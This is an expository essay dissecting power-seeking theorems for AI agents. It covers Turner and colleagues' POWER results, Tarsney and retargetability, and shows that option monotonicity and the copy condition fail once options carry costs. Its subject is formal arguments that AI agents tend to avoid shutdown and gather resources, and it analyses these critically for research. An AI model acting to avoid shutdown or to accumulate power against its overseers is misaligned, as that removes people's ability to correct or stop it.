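# Where power-seeking theorems rely on extra options never being worse, and which results survive when options have costs

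## What the theorems claim, and what it means for extra options never to be worse

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, whereas most people value money only as a means to other things. For AI systems, the shared means usually proposed are staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. Several researchers have tried to turn instrumental convergence into theorems. Their proofs share the premise that giving an agent more options cannot lower the best result it can get, which seems too obvious to need defending.

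Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explained the idea with a chess-playing robot. A robot built only to play chess has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't play chess while it is off. Omohundro also argued that more space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, hedged the claim about resources, writing that more of them "usually" allow better outcomes.

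The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He held that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. That inference can fail when getting those things has costs. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, both separate the claim that something would help from the claim that agents would pursue it. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it. Gallow says a billionaire's fortune might well serve his ends, but he will not pursue it because he values the time it would take more than the wealth.

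The informal thesis also leaves "a wide range of goals" vague, and the theorems are meant to make it exact. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) hold an environment fixed, vary the goal, and count the goals for which keeping options open is best.

### The vocabulary of the theorems

In a small example environment, an agent stands at a fork. Going left takes it to a place *a*, where it stays for good. Going right takes it to a junction, from which it can move to *b1* or *b2* and stay there for good.

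The fork environment is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action alone. It has five states, and the probabilities of the next state after the junction don't depend on how the agent got there. A *reward function* represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. For example, it could give 0.5 to *a*, 0.9 to *b1*, 0.2 to *b2*, and 0 to the fork and the junction. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "right at the fork, then *b1*".

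The *discount rate* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so at γ = 0.5 a reward two steps away counts for a quarter of its full amount. The *optimal value* of a state is the highest expected total of discounted reward that any policy achieves from it. At γ = 0.9, the policy that ends in *b1* earns 7.29 from the fork and the policy that ends in *a* earns 4.5, so the fork's optimal value is 7.29. At γ = 0.5, the policy that ends in *a* earns more, 0.5 compared with 0.45, because *b1* is one step further away.

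*Average reward* is what a policy earns per step in the long run. It is 0.9 for the policy that settles in *b1* and 0.5 for the one that settles in *a*. The extra step no longer matters. Turner and colleagues treat the case γ = 1 as maximising average reward, and some of their most widely applicable results concern agents that do this.

The *orbit* of a goal is the set of goals that result from reassigning its rewards among the states. Shuffling 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2 among *a*, *b1* and *b2* gives six goals, and four of them put the 0.9 on the right. Shuffling the two zeros as well gives sixty goals, and going right gives the higher average reward under forty of them. Turner and colleagues count an inequality as true for most goals when, in every orbit, at least as many goals strictly satisfy it as strictly satisfy its reverse. Ties count for neither side, and "most" can mean exactly half.

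Researchers disagree about how much can be inferred from such a count about a real agent. Thorstad takes an environment with a shutdown state and two rooms, and a goal that assigns 3 to shutdown and at most 2 to any other state. An agent with that goal shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with the 1 assigned to a state in the right-hand room produces a new goal that sends the agent into that room. But the agent maximises the goal it has, not rearrangements of it, so Thorstad concludes that the count is almost no guide to what the agent will do. Turner and colleagues allow in a footnote that designers may be likelier to specify some members of an orbit than others. Another worry is whether optimal policies are a good model of trained systems. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* is a plain-language companion to the paper. In 2023 its author added a note calling the post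 "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. These objections concern what people infer from the theorems. Whether the theorems still hold once options have costs is a question about their premises, and it has a more definite answer.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how probable a choice is when the agent's goal is random, instead of counting orbits. The agent faces a decision tree, passing through choices and chance events to a final outcome. Its goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Tarsney allows any probability distribution over these functions that treats the outcomes alike, excludes no range of utility functions in advance, and gives probability zero to the agent being indifferent among all outcomes.

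### Option monotonicity

An *option* is one course the agent could follow, described by what it leads to. An *option set* contains all the options open to the agent from a given position. Write u(x) for the worth of option x according to some goal. *Option monotonicity* is then the property that

if X ⊆ Y, then max {u(x) : x in X} ≤ max {u(y) : y in Y}.

If X is part of Y, the best member of X is also a member of Y, so the best member of Y is at least as good. With the rewards above, an agent that can only have *a* gets 0.5. Adding *b2*, worth 0.2, leaves the agent with 0.5, while adding *b1* raises this to 0.9. Since the inequality holds for each goal, it also holds for any weighted average over goals.

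Authors in this literature tend to state the premise in passing. Tarsney remarks in the middle of a proof that adding lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) to a set "can't reduce the maximum expected utility". In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model an agent that spends resources across separate regions of a universe, and they write that resources "can only lead to more freedom of action, they are never detrimental". Their remark is about things an agent might own rather than about sets, as Tarsney's is, so it follows from the formula only if owning those things enlarges the agent's option set in the way the formula requires.

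That way is demanding. First, every option in X has to reappear unchanged in Y. Economists make a similar assumption about goods, called *free disposal*, which says that owners can throw away what they don't want at no cost. It often fails. For example, stopping a large power station can be so expensive that its operators would rather pay customers to take the electricity. Similarly, suppose an agent acquires a machine that it must either guard or pay to scrap. Before, it could carry on as usual, which was worth 0.5. Now it can carry on while guarding the machine or after paying to scrap it, each worth 0.4, or do whatever the machine makes possible. If nothing the machine makes possible is worth more than 0.4, the agent's best option falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The formula is still true, but it doesn't apply here because the new set does not contain the old one, so we cannot use it to show that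 acquiring the machine did no harm.

The formula also uses the same u on both sides, so it assumes that an option's worth doesn't depend on what else is on offer. This assumption fails for a diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine because he dislikes looking either mean or extravagant. If the restaurant adds a bottle cheaper than the rest, he switches to what used to be the cheapest, although the other wines and their prices haven't changed. If he would have enjoyed his old choice more, the longer list has left him worse off. Tarsney excludes such agents by assuming expected-utility maximisation, which gives the agent one fixed ranking of positions regardless of the alternatives. Gallow offers a case that is harder to classify, in which people may resent someone who has a larger menu than they do. If the modeller counts the resentment as part of what each old option now leads to,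 the old options have changed. If the modeller leaves it out, the options are the same but their worth now depends on the menu. Either way, monotonicity doesn't show that the larger menu is at least as good.

Finally, valuing a set by its maximum assumes that the chooser will pick the member that the valuer ranks highest. If a chooser with the opposite ranking picks from {0.5, 0.9, 0.2}, the result is 0.2, which is worse than having only the 0.5. Extra options can also do harm when the chooser picks at random. Adding a 0.2 option to a set containing only 0.5 lowers the average result from 0.5 to 0.35. Tarsney explicitly assumes that agents are certain that their utilities will not change and that they will go on maximising them.

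Turner and colleagues show in an appendix what happens when the agent cannot find its best option. They note that some policy has the reader buying the winning lottery ticket, but no one would say the reader has the power to win. Their example has an astronomically large number of actions. On the left, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third end state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. The theorem implies that the agent has more power on the right, where it can reach three end states instead of two. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never discover the single actions that lead to the third and fourth end states, so it effectively has one end state on the right and two on the left.

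### A triviality and a substantive claim

Option monotonicity is mathematically trivial because adding options to a set cannot lower its maximum value. Gallow points out that if "power" means being able to pursue one's ends without incurring costs, having more of it is never bad. The same is true of cost-free birthday candles, yet nobody expects superintelligent machines to wield them.

"Staying alive enlarges the option set" is a different kind of statement, because it might be false. Tarsney argues that a dead agent has only one lottery over outcomes, the one that follows from its doing nothing, and that a surviving agent could obtain the same lottery by doing nothing. Tarsney calls this "a modicum of idealization". It requires an idle survivor to leave the world just as its death would have left it, needing no upkeep and provoking no reaction to its continued presence. The idealization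 seems fair for a program idling on a spare computer, but less so for an agent whose survival others are spending money to prevent. For resources, the corresponding requirement is that an agent can leave a new resource alone and be in exactly the same position as before. Benson-Tilsen and Soares build this into their model, where unallocated resources carry over to the next step.

Bostrom had already attached such conditions to the informal thesis. He notes that the value of information is never negative in formal models, but that those models assume knowledge has only instrumental value and other agents cannot see into the agent's mind. Intelligence and knowledge take time to acquire and room to store, so an agent may prefer less of them. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life, and then digests part of its own brain.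 Even the agent that wants only 32 paperclips, and gathers resources without limit to check and recheck that it has made them, does so only if there is "no relevant cost" to it. Bostrom's thesis was therefore never that more is better regardless of the drawbacks. The theorems leave those drawbacks out, so a reader has to account for them separately.

### The fork with random goals

The fork also illustrates what the premise contributes when options carry no penalty. Ignoring travel time, suppose the utilities of *a*, *b1* and *b2* are drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Each outcome then has a 1/3 probability of being best, so the right-hand side, which leads to *b1* and *b2*, contains the best outcome with probability 2/3.

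On the left, the expected value of the best option is the mean of one draw, 1/2. On the right, the better of *b1* and *b2* is below a level m only if both are, which has probability m². The density of the better draw is therefore 2m, and its mean is the integral of 2m² from 0 to 1, or 2/3. In general, the best of n such draws averages n/(n+1). *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* uses the same layout, with candy on one side and, after a wait, chocolate or a hug on the other. It also finds that two thirds of reward functions favour waiting when the agent cares a great deal about the future.

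The two results of 2/3 measure different things, a share of goals and an average level of success. They are equal here because the utility of *a* is uniform. The chance that it falls below any level m is m, so the chance that the right-hand side is better equals the expected best utility on that side. With other distributions the two results can differ. When the right-hand side is better, its average margin is 3/8, compared with 1/4 when the left-hand side is better.

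Monotonicity applies to this comparison only after a substitution, because {*a*} is not part of {*b1*, *b2*}. An agent whose favourite is *a* loses by going right. But before the draw, {*b1*} and {*a*} are both worth 1/2, so {*b1*} can replace {*a*} in the comparison, and {*b1*} is part of {*b1*, *b2*}. Adding *b2* cannot lower the value of the best option and sometimes raises it, which brings the average to 2/3. Turner and colleagues' proofs make the same substitution by swapping the labels of states.

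### Three kinds of cost

Extra options can have costs at different points. An agent incurs an *exercise cost* only if it uses the extra option, like a toll on the last stretch of road to *b2*. It incurs a *holding cost* for having the extra options at all, whether or not it uses them, like rent on a storeroom or the guard on the machine. It incurs a *reaching cost* on the way to the options, which may be delay, risk, a fee or the loss of something else. The fork already included a reaching cost, because at γ = 0.5 one step of delay made *a*, worth 0.5, a better destination than *b1*, worth 0.9. An agent that has arrived at the junction has no reaching costs left, but a holding cost continues for as long as the options stay open.

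The simplest way to write any of these into a model is to subtract the same fixed amount of utility for every goal, which assumes that the cost matters equally under every goal. Gallow observes that "a cost is something you don't want", in reply to people who expect resources to come at little cost to a superintelligence. If its desires could be anything, so could its costs. A fixed subtraction suits costs such as lost time or a risk of destruction better than effort or noise, which would not be costs under some goals.

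Exercise costs, however large, don't break the premise that extra options are never worse, because they apply only when the agent uses a new option. Let X be the old options, and let Y be X plus some new options that each have a cost e to use. The best the agent can get from Y is the larger of the best value in X and the best new value after subtracting e, so it is never less than the best value in X. For example, suppose the best old option is worth 0.5 and a new option is worth 0.9. If the cost is 0.3, the agent takes the new option and nets 0.6. If the cost is 0.6, the new option would net 0.3, so the agent keeps its 0.5.

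If the fee on the fork applies only to *b2*, the expected utility of the best option on the right, after the fee, is 1/2 + (1 − e)³/6. Because the utility of *a* is uniform, this is also the share of goals for which going right is better. The share is the familiar 2/3 with no fee, and it falls to about 0.585 at a fee of 0.2, about 0.521 at 0.5, and exactly 1/2 at 1, where *b2* is never worth choosing under any goal. The fee therefore shrinks the larger side's advantage but never makes it a disadvantage.

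All of this depends on *b1* remaining free. If the toll applies to both *b1* and *b2*, an agent that has gone right cannot avoid it, so the toll works as a holding cost even though the agent incurs it when it uses an option.

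## Finding the step in the proofs about optimal policies

The paper that Turner and colleagues published in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has a long appendix of proofs. Its main results about power all depend on one inequality in that appendix, which expresses option monotonicity in the paper's notation. The inequality takes one line, and most of the work goes into defining when one set of options counts as part of another.

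### Options as visit distributions

The paper's running example, which Thorstad borrowed for his objection, is an environment with a shutdown state and two rooms. At the start, the agent can enter shutdown, where it stays for good, or go through the entrance of either room. Beyond the entrances, the left room has states *p1* and *p2*, and the right room has *q1* and *q2*. In the right room, the agent can stay in either state or move to the other. In the left room, it can stay in *p1*, but from *p2* it has to go back to *p1*.

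Turner and colleagues describe a policy by the time it spends in each state, with later steps discounted just as rewards are. These totals make up the policy's *visit distribution*. For example, if γ = 0.5 and an agent already in *p1* stays there, the total for *p1* is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If the agent alternates between *p1* and *p2*, the totals are 4/3 and 2/3. The totals always add up to 1/(1 − γ), here 2, because the total discounted time is the same for every policy. When moves are random, the totals are expected values.

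The policy's value is the sum, over all states, of each state's visit total times its reward. If *p1* has reward 0.2 and *p2* has reward 0.8, staying has value 0.4 and alternating has value 0.8. An option in this paper is therefore a visit distribution, and the option set F(s) of a state s contains the visit distribution of every policy the agent could follow from s.

This definition meets two of the three requirements for option monotonicity. An option's value is a sum of visits times rewards, so it doesn't depend on which other options are available. An optimal policy picks the option with the highest sum under the same goal used to value the set. The third requirement is that the old options reappear unchanged, which is strict under this definition because a visit distribution records everything that happens along the way. One more step of delay, a regular stop for repairs or a small chance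 of breaking down makes it a different option.

An option is *non-dominated* if it is strictly better than all the others for some goal and some discount rate. The proofs can ignore dominated options because removing them doesn't change the maximum. In the right-hand room, for example, alternating between *q1* and *q2* is dominated because it is never better than staying in whichever has the higher reward.

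### POWER

Turner and colleagues measure how well placed an agent is by averaging optimal value over a distribution of goals, with two corrections. An agent has no control over the reward of the state it is already in, so they subtract that. And optimal values grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so they rescale the result:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V\* is the optimal value and R(s) is the reward of the present state. An action seeks POWER, compared with another action, if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average.

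Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In the shutdown state the agent collects the same reward R forever, which is worth R/(1 − γ). Subtracting the present R leaves γR/(1 − γ), and rescaling by (1 − γ)/γ gives R. The average of R is 1/2, so shutdown has a POWER of 1/2. From *q1* the agent can settle in the better of two states on the next step, so *q1* has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards. These are the same two averages as on the two sides of the fork.

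The POWER of *p1* is in between, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). An agent there can also reach two states, but it can visit *p2* only every other step. Its POWER is close to 2/3 when γ is near 0 and the agent cares about little beyond the next step, about 0.611 at γ = 0.5, and 7/12, or about 0.583, at γ = 1.

All these figures depend on the distribution. If the agent's goal is certain to reward only shutdown, shutdown has the greatest POWER of any state. A state with more POWER can also be a detour for most goals, as an example in an appendix to the paper shows. To say that *q1* has more POWER than *p1* without choosing a distribution, Turner and colleagues need a way to compare the states across whole families of goals.

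### Copies and votes

From *p1* the agent has two options: stay, or alternate between *p1* and *p2*. From *q1* it has three: stay, alternate between *q1* and *q2*, or move to *q2* and stay there. Swapping the labels *p1* with *q1* and *p2* with *q2* turns the two options from *p1* into the first two from *q1*. The third option from *q1* has no counterpart from *p1*. In the paper's terms, F(*q1*) contains a *copy* of F(*p1*).

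X contains a copy of X′ if some relabelling of the states, written φ, turns X′ into part of X. The relabelling must be an *involution*, meaning it swaps some pairs of states and leaves the rest alone, so applying it twice changes nothing. The match must also be exact at every discount rate.

The fork shows how strict this is. The agent reaches *a* in one step by going left, but going right takes it through the junction and it reaches *b1* in two. Swapping labels can't turn one visit distribution into the other, because nothing on the left corresponds to the time spent in the junction. The copy would exist if there were a waiting room on the way to *a*, since we could then swap the waiting room with the junction and *a* with *b1*.

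For agents that maximise average reward, however, the paper uses *recurrent state distributions*, which give the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. The junction's share is zero, so settling in *b1* is an exact counterpart of settling in *a*, with or without the waiting room.

Turner and colleagues liken their count over an orbit to a vote, in which each member of the orbit counts as a vote for the state that has more POWER under it. A member can be a distribution of goals or a single goal, which is a distribution with all its probability on that goal. For example, the goal that assigns 1 to *p1* and *p2* and 0 to every other state counts as a vote for *p1*, because the agent can earn 1/(1 − γ) from *p1* and nothing from *q1*. Exchanging the labels produces a goal that assigns 1 to *q1* and *q2*, which counts as a vote for *q1*. The proof pairs every vote for *p1*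 with a vote for *q1* in this way, so *q1* gets at least as many votes as *p1*.

### The inequality

Let A be the smaller option set and B the larger one, and suppose that φ turns A into a part of B. Write A(R) for the most an agent with goal R can get from A, and φR for the goal after exchanging the rewards in the same way as the labels. For a single goal, Lemma E.21 comes down to two steps:

A(R) = (φA)(φR) ≤ B(φR).

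The equality follows from relabelling alone. If an option spends 4/3 units of time in *p1* and *p1* is worth 0.2, the relabelled option spends 4/3 units in *q1*, which is worth 0.2 under the relabelled goal. Every product in the sum stays the same, so the best total does too.

The step from φA to B, inequality (34) in the paper, holds by option monotonicity because φA is part of B. The full lemma averages both sides over a distribution of goals and allows an increasing function of the maximum in place of the maximum, but neither difference changes the argument.

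The lemma has not yet compared A and B under the same goal. It compares A under one goal with B under another, and Lemma E.24 closes the gap by using the inequality twice. Suppose a goal R votes for the smaller set, so that B(R) < A(R). Because φ undoes itself, applying Lemma E.21 to the goal φR gives A(φR) ≤ B(R). Putting everything in a row,

A(φR) ≤ B(R) < A(R) ≤ B(φR).

The two ends of the row show that φR votes for the larger set.

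In the fork with average reward, φ swaps *a* and *b1*. Suppose R assigns 0.9 to *a*, 0.2 to *b1* and 0.5 to *b2*. The left-hand side is then worth 0.9 and the right-hand side 0.5, so going left is optimal. R's partner assigns 0.2 to *a*, 0.9 to *b1* and still 0.5 to *b2*, so the left-hand side is worth 0.2 and the right-hand side 0.9, and going right is optimal. The row becomes 0.2 ≤ 0.5 < 0.9 ≤ 0.9. The gap between 0.2 and 0.5 comes from the extra option, *b2*.

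The remaining step is a count, in Lemma E.16. Exchanging labels never sends two different goals to the same partner, so at least as many goals in an orbit favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Of the six arrangements of these rewards on the fork, two favour the left, and the lemma matches them with two that favour the right. The other two, which put the 0.9 on *b2*, also favour the right, but the lemma doesn't need them because it guarantees only that at least half of the arrangements favour the right. Turner and colleagues leave open whether the tendency is stronger in environments where many such exchanges work.

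The paper also shows that if at least one option in B outside the copy is non-dominated, the larger set B is strictly ahead, not just at least tied, whenever rewards are drawn independently from the same bounded continuous distribution. The reverse claim, that A does at least as well for most goals, is then false.

### The same step for the probability of being optimal

POWER measures how well the agent does on average, whereas the claims about behaviour depend on the probability that the best option in the whole environment lies in a given set. Lemmas E.26 to E.28 prove these claims in the same way. Let C be the set of all the agent's options, including any in neither A nor B.

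Lemma E.26 contains the monotonicity step, in two forms. Removing competitors from C can't make it less likely that the winner comes from A, because the best remaining competitor is no better than the best one before. Adding the removed competitors to A, so that their wins count as A's, can't lower that probability either. Lemma E.27 applies the relabelling between these two steps.

On the fork with uniform rewards, *a* is the best of the three with probability 1/3. Removing *b2* from the comparison raises that probability to 1/2. Swapping the labels *a* and *b1* then makes *b1* the better of the two with probability 1/2. Restoring *b2* alongside *b1* raises the probability that one of them is best to 2/3. Removing and restoring *b2* can only raise the probability, and relabelling leaves it unchanged. Lemma E.28 then pairs up votes just as Lemma E.24 does.

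This version needs one more condition. Once the extra options are removed, the relabelling must leave the set of other competing options unchanged. The two-room environment with the right-hand room closed fails this condition. An agent maximising average reward can then shut down, stay in *p1*, or alternate between *p1* and *p2*. Staying in shutdown and staying in *p1* are exact copies of each other, but with uniform rewards, shutdown is best with probability 5/12 and staying in *p1* with probability only 1/3. Alternating is best with probability 1/4, and it makes staying in *p1* less likely to be best because alternating is better whenever *p2* has a higher reward than *p1*. Relabelling *p1* as shutdown would turn this third option into alternating between shutdown and *p2*, which the agent cannot do. If shutdown is instead compared with everything the agent can do in the left-hand room,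 no other options remain, and the best option is in the room with probability 7/12, against 5/12 for shutdown.

### The results that depend on it

The main results compare different sets and have different additional requirements. In the table, "most" always has the orbit sense. The results about POWER hold for distributions with bounded rewards, while the results about optimality hold for any distribution.

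| Result | The copy it requires | What else it requires | What follows for most goals | Lemma with the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | The options at s contain a copy of the non-dominated options at s′ | Nothing | s has at least as much POWER as s′, at every γ | E.24 |
| Proposition 6.9, part 1 | The options at s that start with action a contain a copy of those that start with a′ | The agent can't return to s after a′ | Action a leads to at least as much POWER as a′, at every γ | E.24 |
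| Proposition 6.9, part 2 | The same | The agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of these actions, or an equivalent one, at s | Action a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′, at every γ | E.27 and E.28 |
| Proposition 6.12 | The long-run distributions available from s contain a copy of the non-dominated ones available from s′ | γ = 1 | s has at least as much POWER as s′ | E.24 |
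| Theorem 6.13 | A set D of long-run distributions available from s contains a copy of another such set, D′ | No other non-dominated long-run distribution uses a state that D or D′ uses | An agent maximising average reward is at least as likely to find its best option in D as in D′ | E.28 |
| Corollary 6.14 | Follows from Theorem 6.13 | The agent can settle in a state x and also in some other single state | An agent maximising average reward is at least as likely to do best elsewhere as by settling in x | E.28 |

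Each of these conclusions compares only two things. Shutdown has less POWER than *p1* for most goals, and *p1* has less than *q1* for most goals, but according to the paper, this doesn't imply that all three fall in that order for most goals. The two comparisons may hold for different sets of goals.

Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 cover every discount rate, but they require symmetries that Turner and colleagues admit are hard to satisfy. Their example for Proposition 6.9 is a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. They suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it would strictly reduce the available options.

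Theorem 6.13 needs less symmetry because the agent's route doesn't matter in the long run. Turner and colleagues expect it to apply widely in regular environments. For instance, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its long-run distributions fall into three similar groups. But the theorem concerns where the agent ends up, not the actions that take it there. To get a conclusion about an action, Turner and colleagues consider a state where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run distributions and one set contains a copy of the other.

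Corollary 6.14 covers shutdown. Its proof takes D′ to be "settle in x" and D to be everything else the agent could do in the long run, and swaps x with another state y where the agent could settle. D and D′ together cover every long-run option, so the condition on other distributions holds automatically. The agent may still pass through x. For example, a robot that maximises average reward tends not to idle forever on one spot in a room, but it may well cross that spot. If x is a terminal state, however, the agent can't leave once it enters, so it has to avoid x to do better elsewhere. In Pac-Man, if moving left means running into a ghost, that move leaves the player in a single "game over" state forever, while the other directions keep thousands of long-run distributions within reach. Moving left therefore tends not to be optimal, even though most of the goals in question are unrelated to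 the game's score.

The corollary requires only one other state where the agent can stay forever. But staying there forever means spending all of its time there, which leaves none for keeping itself running. This is easy to overlook in a video game, where the agent doesn't need fuel to stay alive.

Turner and colleagues also conjecture that, at discount rates close to 1, optimal policies tend to gather resources to the detriment of other agents. None of the results in the table covers this. To apply one, someone would have to describe an environment with resources and show that an agent with more resources has a copy of the options it would have with fewer. Thorstad objects that even then, the conclusion would have little bearing on whether people lose control, because more POWER makes an agent better placed to achieve its goals even if what it wants is to save the whales.

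### Inclusion and symmetry

The copy condition combines set inclusion and symmetry, which are easy to confuse but give different results on their own. Set inclusion means that the larger set contains every member of a certain smaller set, and perhaps others. Symmetry means that relabelling the states turns the agent's alternatives into members of that smaller set.

When φ leaves every label in place, A is a subset of B. Then A(R) ≤ B(R) for every goal, so there is no need to count how many goals favor each set. This happens when an agent gains options and keeps all its old ones.

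With symmetry alone, φ maps A onto all of B. Lemmas E.21 and E.27 both cover this case, where their inequalities become equalities. For example, on a fork with one place to settle on each side, the goals that favour the left pair one-to-one with those that favour the right, so equally many goals favour each side.

The theorems about shutdown and about larger rooms need both inclusion and symmetry, because the branches they compare are usually separate, as they are on the fork. An agent that enters the right-hand room gives up its options on the left for a set of stand-ins and one extra option. Inclusion guarantees that the extra option does no harm to an agent that already has the stand-ins. Symmetry makes the stand-ins worth as much as the originals when counted over the orbit, but not necessarily for the agent's actual goal, so the theorems hold for most goals rather than all of them.

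So the proofs depend less than one might expect on the claim that extra options are never worse, and more on the claim that the larger branch offers equivalents on equal terms. Equal terms means that an equivalent takes the same number of steps to reach (unless the agent maximises average reward), involves the same risks, and leaves the agent free to spend its time in the same proportions. Turner and colleagues mention that irregular chance events can be enough to prevent a match, and hope for future results about sets of options that are "almost similar".

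The terms also depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room's options, and Proposition 6.9 then implies that going to Dreamland tends to be optimal. If we consider only where the agent stays in the long run and leave out the left-hand room, a single shutdown state is one of three places to settle, and it is the best with probability 1/3. If shutdown is split into ten states, the probability that one of them is best rises to 10/12.

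Thorstad poses this as a dilemma. Either most agents really would go to Dreamland, which gives designers an easy way to keep them harmless, or a sophisticated agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another. The second seems much more plausible. If it is right, the number of states in a region is a poor guide to how agents will treat that region, and the original argument about shutdown relied on such a number. The theorem still holds, but its symmetry condition should be read as a substantive assumption that the agent's goals could distinguish between the states on one side as easily as between those on the other.

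### What a cost has to change

A cost can only stop inequality (34) from applying, not make it false. The inequality stops applying when the cost changes visit distributions so that φA is no longer part of B. An environment with four states is enough to show how this happens.

A robot starts on a charging dock. It can switch to sleep mode permanently, or it can go to work at one of two sites, *b1* and *b2*. It maximises average reward. Assigning the rewards 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0 to the four states in every possible order gives an orbit of 24 goals.

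Suppose first that the robot never needs charging, so it can stay at either site forever or go back and forth to the dock. Corollary 6.14 applies because settling at *b1* can substitute exactly for settling in sleep mode. Working is best for 16 of the 24 goals, and sleep is best for the other 8.

Now suppose that working at *b2* drains the battery, so the robot has to return to the dock after every step there. This is an exercise cost. It replaces the option of staying at *b2* with one in which the robot spends half its time on the dock. Nothing changes at *b1*, so the robot can still settle there, which is enough for the corollary to apply. Working is best for 14 goals and sleeping for 10.

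Finally, suppose that the robot has to return to the dock after every step at either site. It now spends half of its time charging whatever work it does, and no relabelling turns a robot that is always asleep into one that is on the dock half the time. Working therefore no longer contains a copy of sleeping, and it is no longer best for most goals in this orbit. Sleep is best for 14 goals and work for 10. If sleep is worth 0.9, for example, the robot can't do better by working, because the most it can get is the average of 1 and 0.7. The result doesn't reverse for goals in general, since working is still best for three of the four goals that assign 1 to one state and 0 to the rest, but there is no longer a theorem that covers every orbit.

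We can tell whether symmetry or inclusion has failed by removing the extra option and checking whether what is left matches the smaller branch. If the robot needs charging just to keep running, symmetry fails, because even without *b2*, work at *b1* takes up only half the robot's time and so doesn't match sleep. Symmetry also fails when there is a risk on the way to the larger branch. If one robot in ten breaks down on leaving the dock, every working option includes a 10% chance of ending up broken, which sleep mode doesn't.

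But the robot might need charging only because it carries heavy tools for *b2*. Without them, it could stay at *b1* forever, and *b1* would be a perfect stand-in for sleep. Adding the extra option removes that stand-in, so inclusion is what fails here. The theorem doesn't distinguish this robot from the one that always needs charging, because both have the same options and the same 10 goals in favour of work. Free disposal restores the guarantee for the robot with the tools, which can drop them and settle at *b1*, bringing the count back to 14 goals out of 24, but it doesn't help a robot whose own running uses up the battery.

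In all of these cases the cost is time spent somewhere, and some goals reward time on the dock. A fixed penalty that applies under every goal, by contrast, doesn't appear in a visit distribution. If the modeller writes it into the rewards, the relabelling moves it to other states along with the other rewards.

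## Finding it in the results about retargetable decision-makers

The theorems about optimal policies assume an agent that always finds its best option. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops that assumption and proves similar results for agents that choose badly or at random. The value of the options doesn't appear in its central theorem, so option monotonicity can't be one of the premises. The theorem depends instead on whether rearranging an agent's goal would redirect its choice.

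### Pac-Man's three outcomes

The paper's main example reduces the video game Pac-Man to three final outcomes. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can get either a cherry or an apple. This has the same structure as the earlier fork, with death in place of *a*. The agent's goal gives the outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0, and the six possible ways to assign them form an orbit.

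| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

If Pac-Man picks the best outcome, he survives in four of the six cases. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry turns the two cases where death is best into the two where the cherry is best. Swapping the utilities of death and the apple turns them into the two where the apple is best. So each case in which he dies is matched with two in which he survives, and the two cases in which he dies have no matches in common.

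### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli generalise this by replacing the utility function with a *parameter* θ, which can be any setting that affects the agent's choice. Here p(X | θ) is the probability that the agent's outcome is in the set X, given θ. A parameter θ favours a set A over a set B if p(A | θ) is greater than p(B | θ). The orbit of θ is the set of all parameters obtained by permuting θ.

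A decision procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if a single permutation φ turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B:

if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ).

Proposition 3.4 states that in every orbit of such a procedure, at least as many parameters favour B as favour A. For Pac-Man, swapping death and the cherry is enough to show this.

The stronger version, *n-fold retargetability*, requires n permutations for each orbit. They must meet three conditions for every parameter θ in the orbit that favours A:

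1. Each permutation turns θ into a parameter that favours B.
2. Each of the resulting parameters is one that the procedure is allowed to have.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even if they start from different ones.

By Theorem 3.6, every orbit then contains at least n times as many parameters that favour B as favour A. To prove this, suppose that k parameters in an orbit favour A. The first permutation sends them to k different parameters, because a permutation can be undone and so never sends two parameters to the same one. By the first two conditions, these new parameters are all allowed and favour B. The second permutation sends the original k to another k parameters that favour B, and the third condition ensures that the two sets don't overlap. Together, the n permutations give nk parameters that favour B. For Pac-Man, k and n are both 2, which gives the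 four rows in which he lives.

This proof doesn't compare the values of options, and one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples has no utilities. In that example, Pac-Man's parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and he dies if it is 1 and lives otherwise. This rule is 5-fold retargetable because 1 can be swapped with each of the other five numbers, so at least five times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

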